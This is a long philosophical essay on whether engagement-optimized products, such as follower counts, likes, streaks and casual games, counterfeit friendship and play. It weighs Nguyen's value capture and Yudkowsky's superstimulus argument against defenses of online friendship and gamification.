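# Follower counts, streamers, badges and casual games as evidence that optimization produces counterfeit friendship and play

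## What friendship, play and engagement mean in this argument

A social media company records a follower's tap on a heart under a photograph, but not a friend's phone call to ask how a job interview went. The companies behind social networks, live-streaming sites, casual games and gamified apps (apps that add points, badges, streaks or rankings to something that is not a game) have spent years adjusting their products to raise the numbers they record, such as followers, hours watched, points and daily returns. Some critics conclude that these companies have produced counterfeits of friendship and play, which draw people in as the real things do but lack what makes the real things worth having. They also warn that an artificial intelligence better at raising numbers would do the same thing more thoroughly. Others answer that the friendships and games are real, or that the fault lies with the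 companies' incentives rather than with optimization.

Part of this dispute turns on evidence about users. The rest turns on what friendship and play are.

### Why a list of goods is not enough

The charge of counterfeiting fits most easily with an objective-list theory of well-being, the view that certain things are good for a person in themselves. A typical list, from the philosopher Brad Hooker, includes pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (Tollefsen, 2020) examines the work of the legal philosopher John Finnis, who names play as a basic good alongside life, knowledge, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion.

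The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts such theories with two rivals. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person, so a like that feels as good to her as a phone call is equally good for her, apart from any later consequences. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, so it matters whether she wanted attention or a friend. Economists adopted a version of desire theory because choices are easier to observe than pleasures, and they inferred what people value from what they choose. Under this approach, known as revealed preference, the fact that people keep opening an app is strong evidence that they value it.

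Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the standard case against hedonism. The machine gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, and she cannot tell that none of it is happening. Fletcher points out in *Objective list theories* that life outside the machine contains friendship and achievement that life inside lacks, so a list theorist can easily explain why life outside is better. A desire theorist can explain it too, since the user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Hedonists reply that people may get more pleasure in the long run by believing that friendship matters for its own sake, which would explain the intuition against the machine without making it true. The encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the example. Anyone persuaded by the hedonist reply will have much less reason to worry about a counterfeit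 friendship, provided it is pleasant and stays so.

A list of goods can include friendship and play without explaining what makes them good, and then almost anything called by those names will satisfy it. Some social networks label every accepted contact a "friend", and app stores classify many apps that involve little more than repetitive tapping as "games". Judged by these labels alone, a person with eight hundred contacts and thirty installed games has plenty of friendship and play. To argue that this person is missing something, the critic needs an account of each good.

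### Friendship

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines friendship as mutual goodwill that both people recognize. Goodwill means wishing a person well for that person's own sake. Nobody is friends with wine, because wine cannot return the affection, and a drinker who wishes it well only wants it to keep. Goodwill toward a person is not friendship if it goes only one way, and two strangers who wish each other well are not friends while neither knows it.

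In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle adds that friendship requires a shared life. Spectators can feel sudden goodwill toward a competitor in a contest, but they would not do anything with him or take trouble for him. Friends spend their days together in whatever they love most, whether that is drinking, dice, hunting or philosophy. He says that human beings live together by sharing discussion and thought, not just by feeding in the same place as cattle do. This takes time, which limits how many friends a person can have. One person cannot divide himself among many companions, and sooner or later he would have to celebrate with one while mourning with another. On this account, someone with tens of thousands of followers cannot be friends with all of them, however warmly they feel.

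Later philosophers have kept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* finds mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity in many accounts, and notes that unrequited love makes sense but unrequited friendship does not. This matters for parasocial relationships, the bonds people feel with a performer or character who does not know them. Philosophers disagree more about intimacy. Some say it comes from mutual self-disclosure, when friends tell each other what they would tell nobody else. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett call this "the secrets view" and object that friends are close because they share what they care about, whether or not it is private. A broadcaster who confides in a large audience discloses a good deal, but the disclosure is not mutual. On either view, intimacy would require the audience to share something in return that the broadcaster actually receives.

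### Play

Most philosophical discussion of games starts from Bernard Suits, who summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits (1973) breaks this into a goal, the means of reaching it, rules, and a lusory attitude (from the Latin *ludus*, a game). In golf, the goal is to get the ball into the hole. The rules forbid carrying it there by hand, and golfers accept this because they want to play golf. Thomas Hurka, writing in the New Statesman (2019), notes that a mountain climber would similarly refuse a helicopter ride to the summit.

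In the two halves of their joint paper *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas give different answers to why playing a game can be worthwhile when its goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. Hurka's answer is that good games are difficult, and that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself even when the goal is trivial. He offers a deliberately artificial way to score this. Each goal that a person achieves other than by luck earns one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements therefore score seven. Seven goals score more if they form a pyramid, with two small goals serving each of two middle goals, and both middle goals serving one at the top. The four small goals earn one unit each, the middle ones three each and the top one seven, which makes 4 + 6 + 7 = 17.

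Hurka adds that we may deny significant value to achievements built by repeating the same step. Without this qualification, the formula would rank a login streak close to the pyramid. If an app awards a badge for logging in seven days in a row, each login earns one unit and the badge earns eight, for a total of fifteen, although opening an app seven times is not hard.

Hurka values both a game's difficulty and the player's attitude toward it. Someone who plays for the challenge loves a good thing for the property that makes it good, and Hurka counts that love as a further good. A golfer who plays purely for money is still playing golf, on Suits's definition, but lacks this second good. Rock, paper, scissors has a goal and rules, and children play it willingly, but Hurka calls it "not a very good game" because it is hardly a challenge.

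In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas, John Tasioulas argues in reply that play, not achievement, is the main good in games. Finnis takes a similar view, describing play as performance with no point beyond itself, whether strenuous or relaxed. He later revised this to "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake". That sounds too solemn for a child's pretend tea party, though Tollefsen argues that even a tea party has rudimentary standards that a child can meet well or badly. *Games and the Good Life* defends the view that both play and achievement matter.

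These differences change the verdict on casual games. Suppose a commuter matches coloured tiles for ten minutes because she likes doing it. She is playing in Finnis's original sense, and her play lacks nothing, but she may be playing a poor game by Hurka's standard if the tiles never challenge her. Suppose instead that she is bored with the game and opens it at midnight only to stop a streak from lapsing. She is no longer doing it for its own sake, and something is wrong on both accounts.

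### Engagement and stand-in measures

Companies can readily count engagement, but not goodwill or love of difficulty. Engagement is what a user measurably does with a product, such as clicks, likes, comments, time spent and daily returns. It often serves as a proxy, a countable quantity that people use in place of something valued that is hard to measure. An optimizer is any person, firm or program that chooses actions or designs by how much they raise a particular measure.

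Companies tune products in two main ways. In an A/B test, a company divides users at random, shows one group the existing design and the other a changed one, and compares the groups on a measure it has chosen. For example, 40 per cent of users might return the next day under the old design and 41 per cent when the app awards a badge. If the groups are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the company keeps the badge, whether or not anyone knows why it worked, and tests its next idea against the new version. The other way is to use a program that predicts from past behaviour how likely each user is to click on, comment on or keep watching an item, and that favours the items with high estimates. The company adds what users do next to its records and trains the program on them again. A company can use both methods for years without any employee deciding to replace friendship with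 something else.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. For example, on a small network where nobody is trying to raise the number of comments, a post with many comments is probably one that friends are talking about. Once the company promotes whatever attracts comments, it also promotes quarrels and posts written to get replies, and the number becomes a poorer guide to conversation.

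Goodhart's law is often stated too strongly. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's well-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart had written more cautiously that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, which quotes him, argues that the catchier version cannot be right, since Goodhart advised on the drafting of the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. He evidently thought some targets were worth having. We have to find out case by case how far and how fast a given measure drifts.

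### What would make something a counterfeit

To count as a counterfeit in the critics' argument, something must attract people as the real good does, lack a part that makes that good worth having, and take its place. People might spend time on it that they would otherwise have spent on the good, or stop looking for the good because they think they already have it.

Aristotle says that a man who pretends to love another for his character deserves more blame than a counterfeiter of coins, because he tampers with something more valuable. He adds that a man who talked himself into believing he was loved has only himself to blame. Both cases can arise online, and the working definition covers both because it doesn't require intent to deceive.

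Each condition excludes some cases. A fan's admiration for a singer lacks reciprocity, but if the fan's friendships carry on as before, the admiration has displaced nothing and is just a different thing from friendship. A weaker instance of a good is still real because it has all the essential parts, to a lesser degree. Colleagues who enjoy having lunch together and would be sorry to see each other in trouble are friends of a modest kind. Two people who do little except swap jokes online are probably modest friends too, and their case is close to an example Finnis gives of a relationship of play. An evening of undemanding cards is still play, though weak by Hurka's standard.

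The line between weak and counterfeit friendship or play is not always sharp. Intimacy and difficulty come in degrees, so one observer may see a small amount where another sees none. Mutual recognition seems more clear-cut, but a streamer who reads a viewer's username aloud and thanks him is hard to classify. Examining the like button doesn't settle the question either, because the same heart is part of a real relationship when it comes from a sister who also calls on Sundays, but not when it comes from a stranger.

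### The argument in three premises

With these terms in place, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. The products in question, from follower counts to casual games, are counterfeits of friendship or play.
2. Optimizing stand-in measures made them so.
3. A more capable optimizer, such as a more advanced AI system, would do likewise.

The first premise, that the products are counterfeits, is false if users get everything that the best account of the good requires, or if what they get is thin but displaces nothing. It may also be true of one product and false of another, such as streaming and tile-matching games. If the products are not counterfeits, the second premise, that optimization made them counterfeits, is also false. But the products could be counterfeits for some other reason, and even if optimization did produce them, a more capable optimizer might not repeat the result. Philosophical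 analysis can identify which part of the good to look for, but we need evidence about users to tell whether that part is absent and whether people give up the real thing.

Even if all these products offer counterfeit friendship or play, optimization may not be the cause. People felt attached to radio hosts and film stars long before A/B testing, and a firm funded by advertising might sell counterfeits however it designed its products. Critics have proposed specific mechanisms, including value capture, in which a person comes to make decisions based on a simplified score, and superstimuli, which are artificial triggers stronger than the natural ones our responses evolved for. But the evidence has to show that the products got worse because someone optimized them for a metric. A correlation between high engagement and low satisfaction would not be enough, because lonely or bored people may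 use these products more.

The forecast about more capable optimizers is the part of the argument with the least evidence behind it. "More capable" could mean better at raising the same crude number, in which case the pattern might well continue. It could also mean better at working out what people would value on reflection, and a system with that ability and a reason to use it might give them more real friendship and play. Past products provide some evidence about the first possibility but much less about the second, because the companies that built them mostly selected for what they could count.

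## The case that scores and engagement design produce counterfeits

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) makes the fullest argument that a score can hollow out an activity. Nguyen objects to what happens when people score things that are not games. He does not object to points in general, having played games all his life and written a prize-winning book in praise of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) had made a different argument, about companies that compete to sell temptation. The two arguments support similar conclusions but need different evidence.

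### Why scores are pleasant

Players of computer role-playing games spend hours "grinding", or repeatedly killing the same easy enemies for experience points and gold. Most would avoid work this repetitive anywhere else. The game designer Jane McGonigal attributes their persistence to the steady feedback in games, and she recommends adding similar feedback to jobs, lessons and chores to make them more enjoyable.

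Nguyen agrees that feedback motivates people, but he thinks McGonigal overlooks its drawbacks. In ordinary life we often don't know exactly what we want, and the things we want compete with each other. A parent choosing between working this afternoon and taking the children to the aquarium has no common unit for comparing the two. In a game, the player knows what to aim for, how many points each thing is worth and, afterwards, exactly how well she did. Nguyen calls this experience "value clarity" and thinks it explains much of the pleasure of games.

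A game designer can provide this clarity easily because nobody cared about the goal before the game began. Conversation is harder to score because people talk to persuade, to learn something or to keep a friendship going, and a computer can't measure most of that. A company that wants to score it anyway has to pick something its systems can register, such as whether a reader pressed a button. The user enjoys watching the number rise only if she cares about it, at least for the moment, so she gets the pleasure by changing what she is trying to do. Nguyen writes that gamification "increases our motivation by changing the nature of the activity".

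He accepts that this may do no harm when an activity already has a simple target, as language learning perhaps does. He also calls points on a screen only "design for gamification", because gamification itself happens when a user adopts the points as a main motive. Twitter (now X) offers "an invitation to change our values", which users can decline. His argument therefore doesn't imply that everyone with an account has lost something, or establish how many people accept the invitation.

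### What a like leaves out

Nguyen argues that a like usually records a first impression. A remark that someone thinks about for weeks earns no extra likes, because hardly anyone goes back to find it and press the button. Posts that readers already agree with have an advantage over posts they would need to wrestle with. Nguyen makes this argument in reply to the defense that like counts reflect everybody's values, since one reader likes a post for being funny and another for being kind.

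The like count also ignores how much a post meant to each reader. When Nguyen teaches, he sometimes says things he expects to reach only one or two students, and he is content with that. A like count would make those remarks look like failures. He compares Twitter to Rotten Tomatoes, a website that classifies each film review as positive or negative and publishes the percentage that are positive. A film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100 per cent, while one that half the critics find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50.

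Even if every like were an accurate judgement, Nguyen thinks a shared score would make people's aims more alike. He asks us to imagine artists who each follow their own taste, and then artists who all try to please as many other artists as possible.

Most of his paper concerns truth and understanding, and he mentions friendship only briefly, but the argument extends naturally to it. Suppose a woman posts that her father has died. Two hundred people press the heart, and one old friend drives over with dinner. The count includes the hearts but not the dinner, so it is a poor measure of friendship, but the harm begins only if people let it guide what they do. She might write her next post for the two hundred, or the friend might decide next time that a heart is enough. Something that still feels friendly would then be replacing goodwill toward a particular person, which Aristotle thought essential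 to friendship.

Nguyen cites research showing that tweets expressing strong moral emotions such as outrage are more likely to spread. This supports his claim that popular posts need not be true or helpful. But the research is about which posts get retweeted. For his argument to hold, people must also change what they say, and eventually what they want, to get retweets.

### Why the same score is harmless in a game

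Chess and basketball players keep score too, and Nguyen doesn't think it spoils their games. He builds on Suits's idea that players take on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity. In his terms, achievement players want to win, while striving players adopt the wish to win because they enjoy the struggle. Nguyen and his wife are striving players. When they are evenly matched at a game, neither would want to read a strategy guide to it, since that would ruin the contest. During the game, though, each tries as hard as possible to win.

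A striving player can drop the goal when the game ends. Someone who loses at charades but has a good evening got what he came for. The goal can be as crude as the designer likes, because the player doesn't care about it outside the game.

Players also agree to interpret each other's actions differently during a game, inside what the historian Johan Huizinga called a "magic circle". Nobody takes a blocked pass in basketball as a sign of lasting hostility. But most people on Twitter assume that others are speaking sincerely. Nguyen imagines a user who treats the site as a game, says whatever will win the most likes and then forgets about it. Her own values don't change, but she has misled everyone who believed her. A person who collected affection this way would resemble the man Aristotle describes who pretends to love someone for their character.

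Paying close attention to a score doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. A campaigner who needs followers to have any influence may check the number every day. Nguyen calls such people "value-independent" if they treat the number as information and would refuse to post things that damaged their cause. Observers may find it hard to tell them from people who want followers for their own sake.

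### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, tells the story of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners with them, but her friends were wearing Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily target. Nguyen notes that steps came with a clear number, while "there was no Artbit or Friendbit to compete", and guesses that the friends never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship.

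The step count in this story displaced friendship without resembling it, so it wasn't a counterfeit. A follower count is closer to one, because people can take it as a sign of how much others care about them.

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens in three stages. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of them, usually simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate her decisions, without her adapting it to her own circumstances. A woman might aim for 10,000 steps a day for three months, then ask herself whether her body feels any better and change the target if it doesn't. This is not value capture, because she is using the number as a proxy and still controls the target.

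One harm of capture is that it makes a person's goals thinner. A Fitbit doesn't measure the camaraderie of a team sport or the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake, so someone who exercises for steps has no reason to seek out either. The other harm is that she hands over the work of deciding what is worth wanting. Nguyen's example of this work is his own rock climbing. He first tried to climb routes with higher and higher difficulty grades, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant routes that he could climb delicately and with control, and he came home happy. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that boredom and interest help us find out whether our goals suit us. A person who adopts an institution's number as it stands can't make such adjustments, because she has no say in how Fitbit counts steps or how Twitter counts likes.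 Nguyen compares her position to clicking "agree" on a software licence, which she can only accept as a whole.

He doesn't claim that this always leaves people worse off. Many people buy a Fitbit because they hope that caring about the number will get them walking. He argues that people's lives go better when they fit their values to their own personalities and circumstances, and he doesn't rest this on an appeal to autonomy, about which he says he is undecided. His claim is plausible for a climber who can choose among several kinds of climbing, but a man who would otherwise spend every evening on the sofa may well be better off captured by his step count.

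Nguyen's best evidence that capture happens comes from law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what changed after *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Applicants had previously compared schools with different missions, such as corporate practice or serving a poor community, which pushed them to think about what they wanted. After the rankings appeared, most applicants chose by rank. Some did so because employers cared about rank, which is a sensible response to an incentive rather than capture. But Espeland and Sauder report that a majority seemed to care about the rankings directly.

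The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, with no concrete reward for a high position. The committee behind it published a long report explaining how crude the ranking was, but governments largely ignored the report and competed to move up. They may have wanted the prestige, so even this case does not isolate the effect of the number itself.

### From gamification to bureaucracy

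In January 2026 Nguyen published *The Score*, a book for general readers that places likes and badges in a longer history. He told Prospect magazine, in *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), that he had set out to explain the algorithms and gamification of the past twenty years, but came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year spread of data collection. He called gamification "just one head of the hydra, which is the bureaucracy". He mostly avoids the word "gamification" in the book, partly because people dispute its meaning and partly because the effect can occur without anyone intending it, as with rock climbing's difficulty grades, which nobody added to hook climbers.

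The shift also gives Nguyen a new explanation of why scores are so thin, which he takes from the historian Theodore Porter. He explains it to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*. A professor's written comments on an essay can cover rigour, creativity or whatever else matters in that essay, but a colleague in the business school may not understand them, and nobody can average them. Letter grades are easy to understand across departments and easy to average because they leave out most of the detail. If Porter is right, a more careful metric would be only a limited improvement, because an institution can use a number widely only if it stays simple. Nguyen made the same point about social media in an interview with Kat Johnson of Audible. Everyone can count likes in the same way, as they can count years of life, but people would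 count joy or community differently.

He calls the distance between what matters and what institutions can easily track "the gap". In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), he recalled a conference six or seven years earlier with machine-learning researchers who were building systems to make art. He asked how they defined good art, and they said they used Netflix's data on hours of engagement. "You're optimizing for addiction," he told them. They offered to switch if he could show them a better large database, and he said he didn't think there would ever be one. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how people can knowingly choose a poor stand-in measure.

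Nguyen's earlier paper explained why game scores are harmless mainly by pointing to the separation between games and ordinary life. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, his book of the same name instead explains it by who is in charge. A player who dislikes a game can stop and pick another, but an employee who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. The Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026) similarly reports that he describes capture as losing the ability to opt out and ask whether something matters.

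Control explains some cases better than separation does. Connor, a caller to Science Friday, had lost one of his dogs and began taking the younger one hiking on the Appalachian Trail. He set a target of 300 miles for the year, recorded every hike in a spreadsheet and became obsessed with it. He said it had transformed his relationship with the dog. Nguyen called the story ideal because Connor was using the score to get the life he wanted, even though nothing separated the hikes from the rest of his life.

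The emphasis on control, however, makes the case against social media less clear. Most people chose to install Instagram and can delete it, just as they can put away a board game. They can't change how it counts likes, and leaving is hard for anyone whose friends make all their plans there, but that is still much less serious than losing a job. A streamer who lives on subscriptions is much more like an employee than her viewers are.

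The focus on bureaucracy also weakens the link between capture and engagement design. Nguyen's own worst experience of capture involved rankings of philosophy journals and departments. He recounts in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* that he became obsessed with moving up and wrote philosophy that bored him. Nobody had designed those rankings to keep philosophers coming back. Capture can therefore happen without optimization for engagement, even to people who entered a badly paid profession for love, although such optimization may make it more common.

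### The superstimulus argument

Yudkowsky explains the idea of a superstimulus with a chocolate bar. A taste for sugar, salt and fat led hunter-gatherers to nourishing food, because the taste and the nourishment usually came together. A manufacturer can now separate them and make something that appeals to that taste more strongly than any food our ancestors ate. Buyers notice how good it tastes, but "we can't taste healthfulness", so the manufacturer has no equally strong incentive to make it healthy.

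Competition then keeps the process going. Yudkowsky argues that a game company might not stop short of ruining its players, even though they need jobs to pay their subscriptions, because a rival whose game is 5 per cent more addictive might take half of its customers. He made up the figures for illustration, but small advantages do accumulate, and a company can pursue them without asking whether players are enjoying themselves more. If each new version of a game holds players 5 per cent longer than the last, they play about 63 per cent longer after ten versions (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

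Players could refuse, but Yudkowsky thinks that refusing always takes some effort. Human willpower evolved to deal with weaker temptations, and he suspects that stronger ones exhaust it faster.

His examples are mostly about food, beauty and games. He guesses that game designers rely on challenges that are neither too easy nor impossible, unpredictable rewards, a rising score and the company of other players. He comes closest to discussing friendship at the end of the essay, where he cites a novel by Simon Funk in which artificial children, cuter and more fun to raise than real ones, drive biological humans extinct. A commenter on the essay gave a more modest example. For most of human history, a friendly voice meant that somebody was there, but as a child the commenter preferred the video game *Megaman 64* to going outside because its spoken dialogue gave a "false social presence".

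The essay contains more reasoning than evidence. It opens with the deaths of at least three people who had played online games for days without rest. Such extreme cases are weak evidence about ordinary players, as Yudkowsky partly concedes. Another reader, who was unusually prone to getting hooked on certain games and had never bought *World of Warcraft* for that reason, pointed out that the market might limit how addictive games become. If enough people are this cautious, a company loses sales by making its game too addictive. But people need warning to be cautious, and a free app that becomes a little more absorbing with each update gives them less warning than a game with a notorious reputation.

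### Who is doing the optimizing

In value capture, the user optimizes by adopting a number she sees as her goal and changing her behaviour to raise it. In Yudkowsky's story, the seller optimizes, and the user doesn't need to see a number. When a man watches one video after another until two in the morning, the company's score is the number of minutes he watched, though he may have no score himself.

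Scores and engagement design can work together. Nguyen thinks it plausible that Twitter's makers designed it to be pleasurable and addictive for profit, and that users then gamified their conversations for pleasure. He compares the result to shoes designed to look good in the shop, whether or not they are good to walk in. Similarly, if people return to an app each day because they have started to care about a streak, the streak has increased the seller's daily user count.

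The mechanisms nevertheless lead to different predictions. If value capture is at work, people should post differently when a site hides its likes, perhaps writing more for a few friends and less to please everyone. The effect should be stronger on people who post than on people who only read. Value capture should also appear where nobody profits from it, and some people should carry on after they stop enjoying themselves, as Nguyen did with his journal articles. It would count against the theory if hiding the numbers changed little, or if people who watched their numbers closely readily gave them up when they got in the way of a friendship.

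Asking people what they value is not enough to detect capture, because in one form Nguyen describes, a person's stated values stay the same but she starts using the number to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about wisdom and still judge each of her papers by its citations. Similarly, someone could tell a survey that friends matter most to her and then judge every conversation by its likes. Researchers have to look at what she chooses when friendship and likes conflict. They also have to separate capture from ordinary incentives, since a person who earns money from her followers has a reason to want more of them even if she doesn't care about the number itself. It would help to know whether she kept chasing followers after the money stopped.

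If the superstimulus account is correct, hiding the likes should make much less difference, because the company can still record minutes of use and keep selecting for them. Each round of tuning should increase use while the benefit to users stays flat or falls, and many users should wish they used the product less. The account would be much weaker if the more absorbing versions also left people better off by their own later judgement, or if companies regularly lost customers by making products too hard to put down.

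Calling a product a superstimulus also requires identifying the evolved cue it exaggerates. This is easy for a chocolate bar, since anyone can compare its sugar content with that of fruit. It is harder to name what a heart on a screen exaggerates. A heart is a much weaker sign of affection than a friend's smile, although a person can receive hundreds of hearts in a day. Until researchers show that a product triggers some social response more strongly than the company of friends does, calling it a superstimulus adds little to the observation that people use it a lot.

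## The replies that these are real goods, or that incentives are to blame

Nguyen and Yudkowsky both assume that people get less from these products than they seem to. Some of their opponents disagree because they think that friends who meet online are real friends, and that points can make a dull task easier to finish. Others agree that some products are hollow but blame how companies make money, and see nothing wrong with measuring things and trying to raise the numbers.

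### Whether people can become friends by text

Philosophers were arguing about online friendship before Facebook existed. In *Unreal Friends?*, Cocking and Matthews (2000) considered two people who meet through email or a chat room and never see each other. They concluded that a close friendship between such people is "simply psychologically impossible", even if both are sincere. They excluded existing friends who keep in touch by email, and left open whether video calls would be enough.

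Cocking and Matthews base their argument on the signals that people give off without choosing to. Suppose a woman has three deadlocks on her front door and thinks she is just prudent. A friend who watches her fuss over them can see that she is frightened, and can tease her about it or try to reassure her. Cocking and Matthews think that close friendship consists partly of such exchanges, in which each person notices what the other is like and responds, and both change a little as a result. They argue that friends need this whether the bond rests on similarity, on shared secrets or on the way friends shape each other's characters. In an email, the woman chooses what to mention, takes as long as she likes, and nobody interrupts her. She won't mention her fear, because she doesn't know she has it.

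Two conscientious people might try to make up for this by reporting everything about themselves. Cocking and Matthews reply that these "diligent disclosers" would still leave out whatever they hadn't noticed about themselves. The reporting would also spoil the exchanges it was meant to replace. When one friend rolls her eyes at another's sarcastic remark, the moment is playful because it is quick, and a written description of the eye-roll would not have the same effect.

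Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson came to a milder conclusion. They accept that online friendship is possible but deny that it can be friendship of Aristotle's highest kind, which rests on admiration for the other person's character. Kaliarnta (2016) sets out their argument in *Using Aristotle's theory of friendship to classify online friendships* in order to reject it. In their example, Alice and Betty become close online, and Alice later learns by chance that Betty has been hiding a disability. Fröding and Peterson conclude that Alice had admired someone she only partly knew. Kaliarnta asks what a disability has to do with Betty's character. She also cites a reply by Bülow and Felix, who think Betty may show her character better online, where other people's assumptions about disability don't get in the way.

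Fröding and Peterson also require both friends to be "fine, noble and excellent in every aspect", a standard that few people who have lunch together every week would meet. A critic who calls online friendship counterfeit has to compare it with ordinary friendship, so Fröding and Peterson's argument, even if sound, does little to support the criticism.

Alexis Elder, the philosopher who wrote *Friendship, Robots, and Social Media*, uses Aristotle to defend online friendship. She starts from his contrast between friends and cattle, and titles one chapter "Humans Aren't Cows". If friends share a life through conversation, those who talk over their day by message are living together in the sense that matters. In a passage that Kaliarnta quotes, Elder writes that they "needn't be grazing in the same field". She also thinks the internet can make people easier to know, because online conversations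 leave a record. If someone tells a friend one thing about a social issue and fills his Facebook page with the opposite, the friend can see the contradiction.

Such a record exposes inconsistency, but it wouldn't reveal the locks on the door. Cocking and Matthews still have a point, then, about people who have only exchanged text, but fewer online relationships now fit that description. Kaliarnta observes that most people on social networks are connected to others who know them offline. If a teenager claims on Facebook to love Jane Austen, her friends may ask in public when she started reading Austen. In an eight-year study of American teenagers, the researcher danah boyd met a 16-year-old who saw no reason to put true information on his profile, since his friends would know he was joking.

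Some evidence also counts against the claim of impossibility. Kaliarnta describes a study by McKenna and colleagues in which people with social anxiety or poor social skills reported that they could express their true selves better online. When the researchers contacted the respondents again two years later, most of the relationships these people had formed online had lasted. A relationship can last without being close, and any pairs who had met in person by then no longer fitted Cocking and Matthews's description. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing of value can start online.

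Briggle, in *Real friends*, goes further and argues that offline life can itself be constrictive and insincere. He gives the example of an accountant who can't quite be herself at work, on her volleyball team or in her poetry club, because people in each place already have expectations of her. She might be franker with a distant correspondent. That may well be true, though it is easier to be frank with someone who will never need her help in person.

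Online games provide a better answer to Cocking and Matthews, because players do things together as well as talk. Kaliarnta reports the philosopher Nicholas Munn's argument that members of groups in *World of Warcraft* show each other what they are like as they plan and fight together, and grow closer over time. Many players in a study by Cole and Griffiths said they had made lifelong friends through such games. One of Yudkowsky's readers refused to buy *World of Warcraft* for fear of getting hooked. People can evidently make real friends through a product that is very hard to put down, so its pull alone doesn't show that the friendships are hollow.

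### What this defense leaves out

Everyone in these examples writes to, talks with or plays alongside someone in particular. A follower count can rise without any of that. If ten thousand people follow a woman who posts about her garden, they may learn a lot about her from Elder's "paper trails", but she learns nothing about most of them. Her relationship with those followers doesn't meet Aristotle's condition that each person recognizes the other's goodwill, even if friendships conducted by message do.

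The evidence about messaging has the same limit. *Connecting with Friends Online* (Scott et al., 2022) cites research by Desjarlais and Joseph linking instant messaging and similar services to better close friendships, through greater self-disclosure online and offline. This is evidence for the value of talking to friends, but not of collecting followers. Companies also have relatively little to optimize in messaging, because a message goes to the person it is addressed to, whereas a ranking program determines who sees a post. The defenders' best examples therefore come from the parts of social media that the critics have least reason to attack.

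Counts can intrude on messaging too. Snapchat's "Snapstreak" records the number of consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other photos. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes users who maintain their streaks by sending a black photograph to every friend on the list every day. These friends know each other and the messages go both ways, so the friendship may lack nothing, but the daily message has become a chore. A black photograph might reassure a friend that she hasn't been forgotten, but less so if she knows that everyone else got one.

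In her book, Elder compares some robot companions to counterfeit currency, so she doesn't treat every substitute for friendship as real. She disagrees with the critics about which things deserve the comparison.

### Whether points can improve an activity

McGonigal, the game designer who wants to add feedback to jobs and chores, makes the most ambitious case for scores outside games. She thinks it's a waste to use designers' knowledge only for entertainment. In *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, Egerton (2025) quotes her asking why we don't use it to "fix what's wrong with reality". Egerton's example is the tax return. If filling one in were fun, people would file the same return without the boredom, and fewer would give up halfway.

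Egerton's definition of gamification makes this hope easier to assess. He says that someone gamifies an activity by adding game-like features that change at least some participants' goals, while the activity remains the kind of thing it was. His example is Freeletics, a fitness app that gives users points and a leaderboard position for completing bursts of hard exercise. The activity is still exercise even when some users do it to keep their place on the leaderboard.

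McGonigal's case is strong when the benefit doesn't depend on the motive. Press-ups strengthen someone who does them for points as much as someone who does them for her health. Friendship does depend on the motive, because it includes wishing the other person well for her own sake. A man who visits a sick friend only to keep up a streak may bring soup, and the friend may be glad of it, but he isn't acting as a friend. Play is similar, at least for Finnis, who thinks people must do it for its own sake. McGonigal's argument therefore supports gamified exercise and paperwork much better than it supports the products in this dispute.

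In *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, Browning and Adams (2023) reject Nguyen's thesis outright. They call social media "an utterly transformative technology" and recall A. J. Liebling's 1960 joke that freedom of the press is guaranteed only to those who own one. The joke is a reminder that people have reasons to use Twitter that have nothing to do with its score. For example, a nurse who could never have owned a newspaper can now tell the public about a shortage of beds.

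Nguyen's definition leaves room for such a nurse, who hasn't made the points her main motive. Egerton makes a similar point with a bored shop manager who watches his staff on CCTV and gives them scores. He hasn't gamified the work for his staff, who don't know about the scores and work as before. If most people on Twitter pay as little attention to their likes as the nurse pays to her points, it would be wrong to say that Twitter gamifies communication in general. But if a ranking program shows well-liked posts to more people, even a user who doesn't care about the number of likes has to write posts that readers will like in order to be heard. That is an ordinary incentive rather than value capture, though it could change her writing in much the same way.

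### Whether people can protect themselves

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about superstimuli that people who know they can't resist chocolate bars can choose to work somewhere without a vending machine. Economists have modelled many such situations, he wrote, and their models keep implying that giving people ways to control themselves is enough, unless people overestimate their self-control. Anyone who wants further regulation therefore has to argue that they do.

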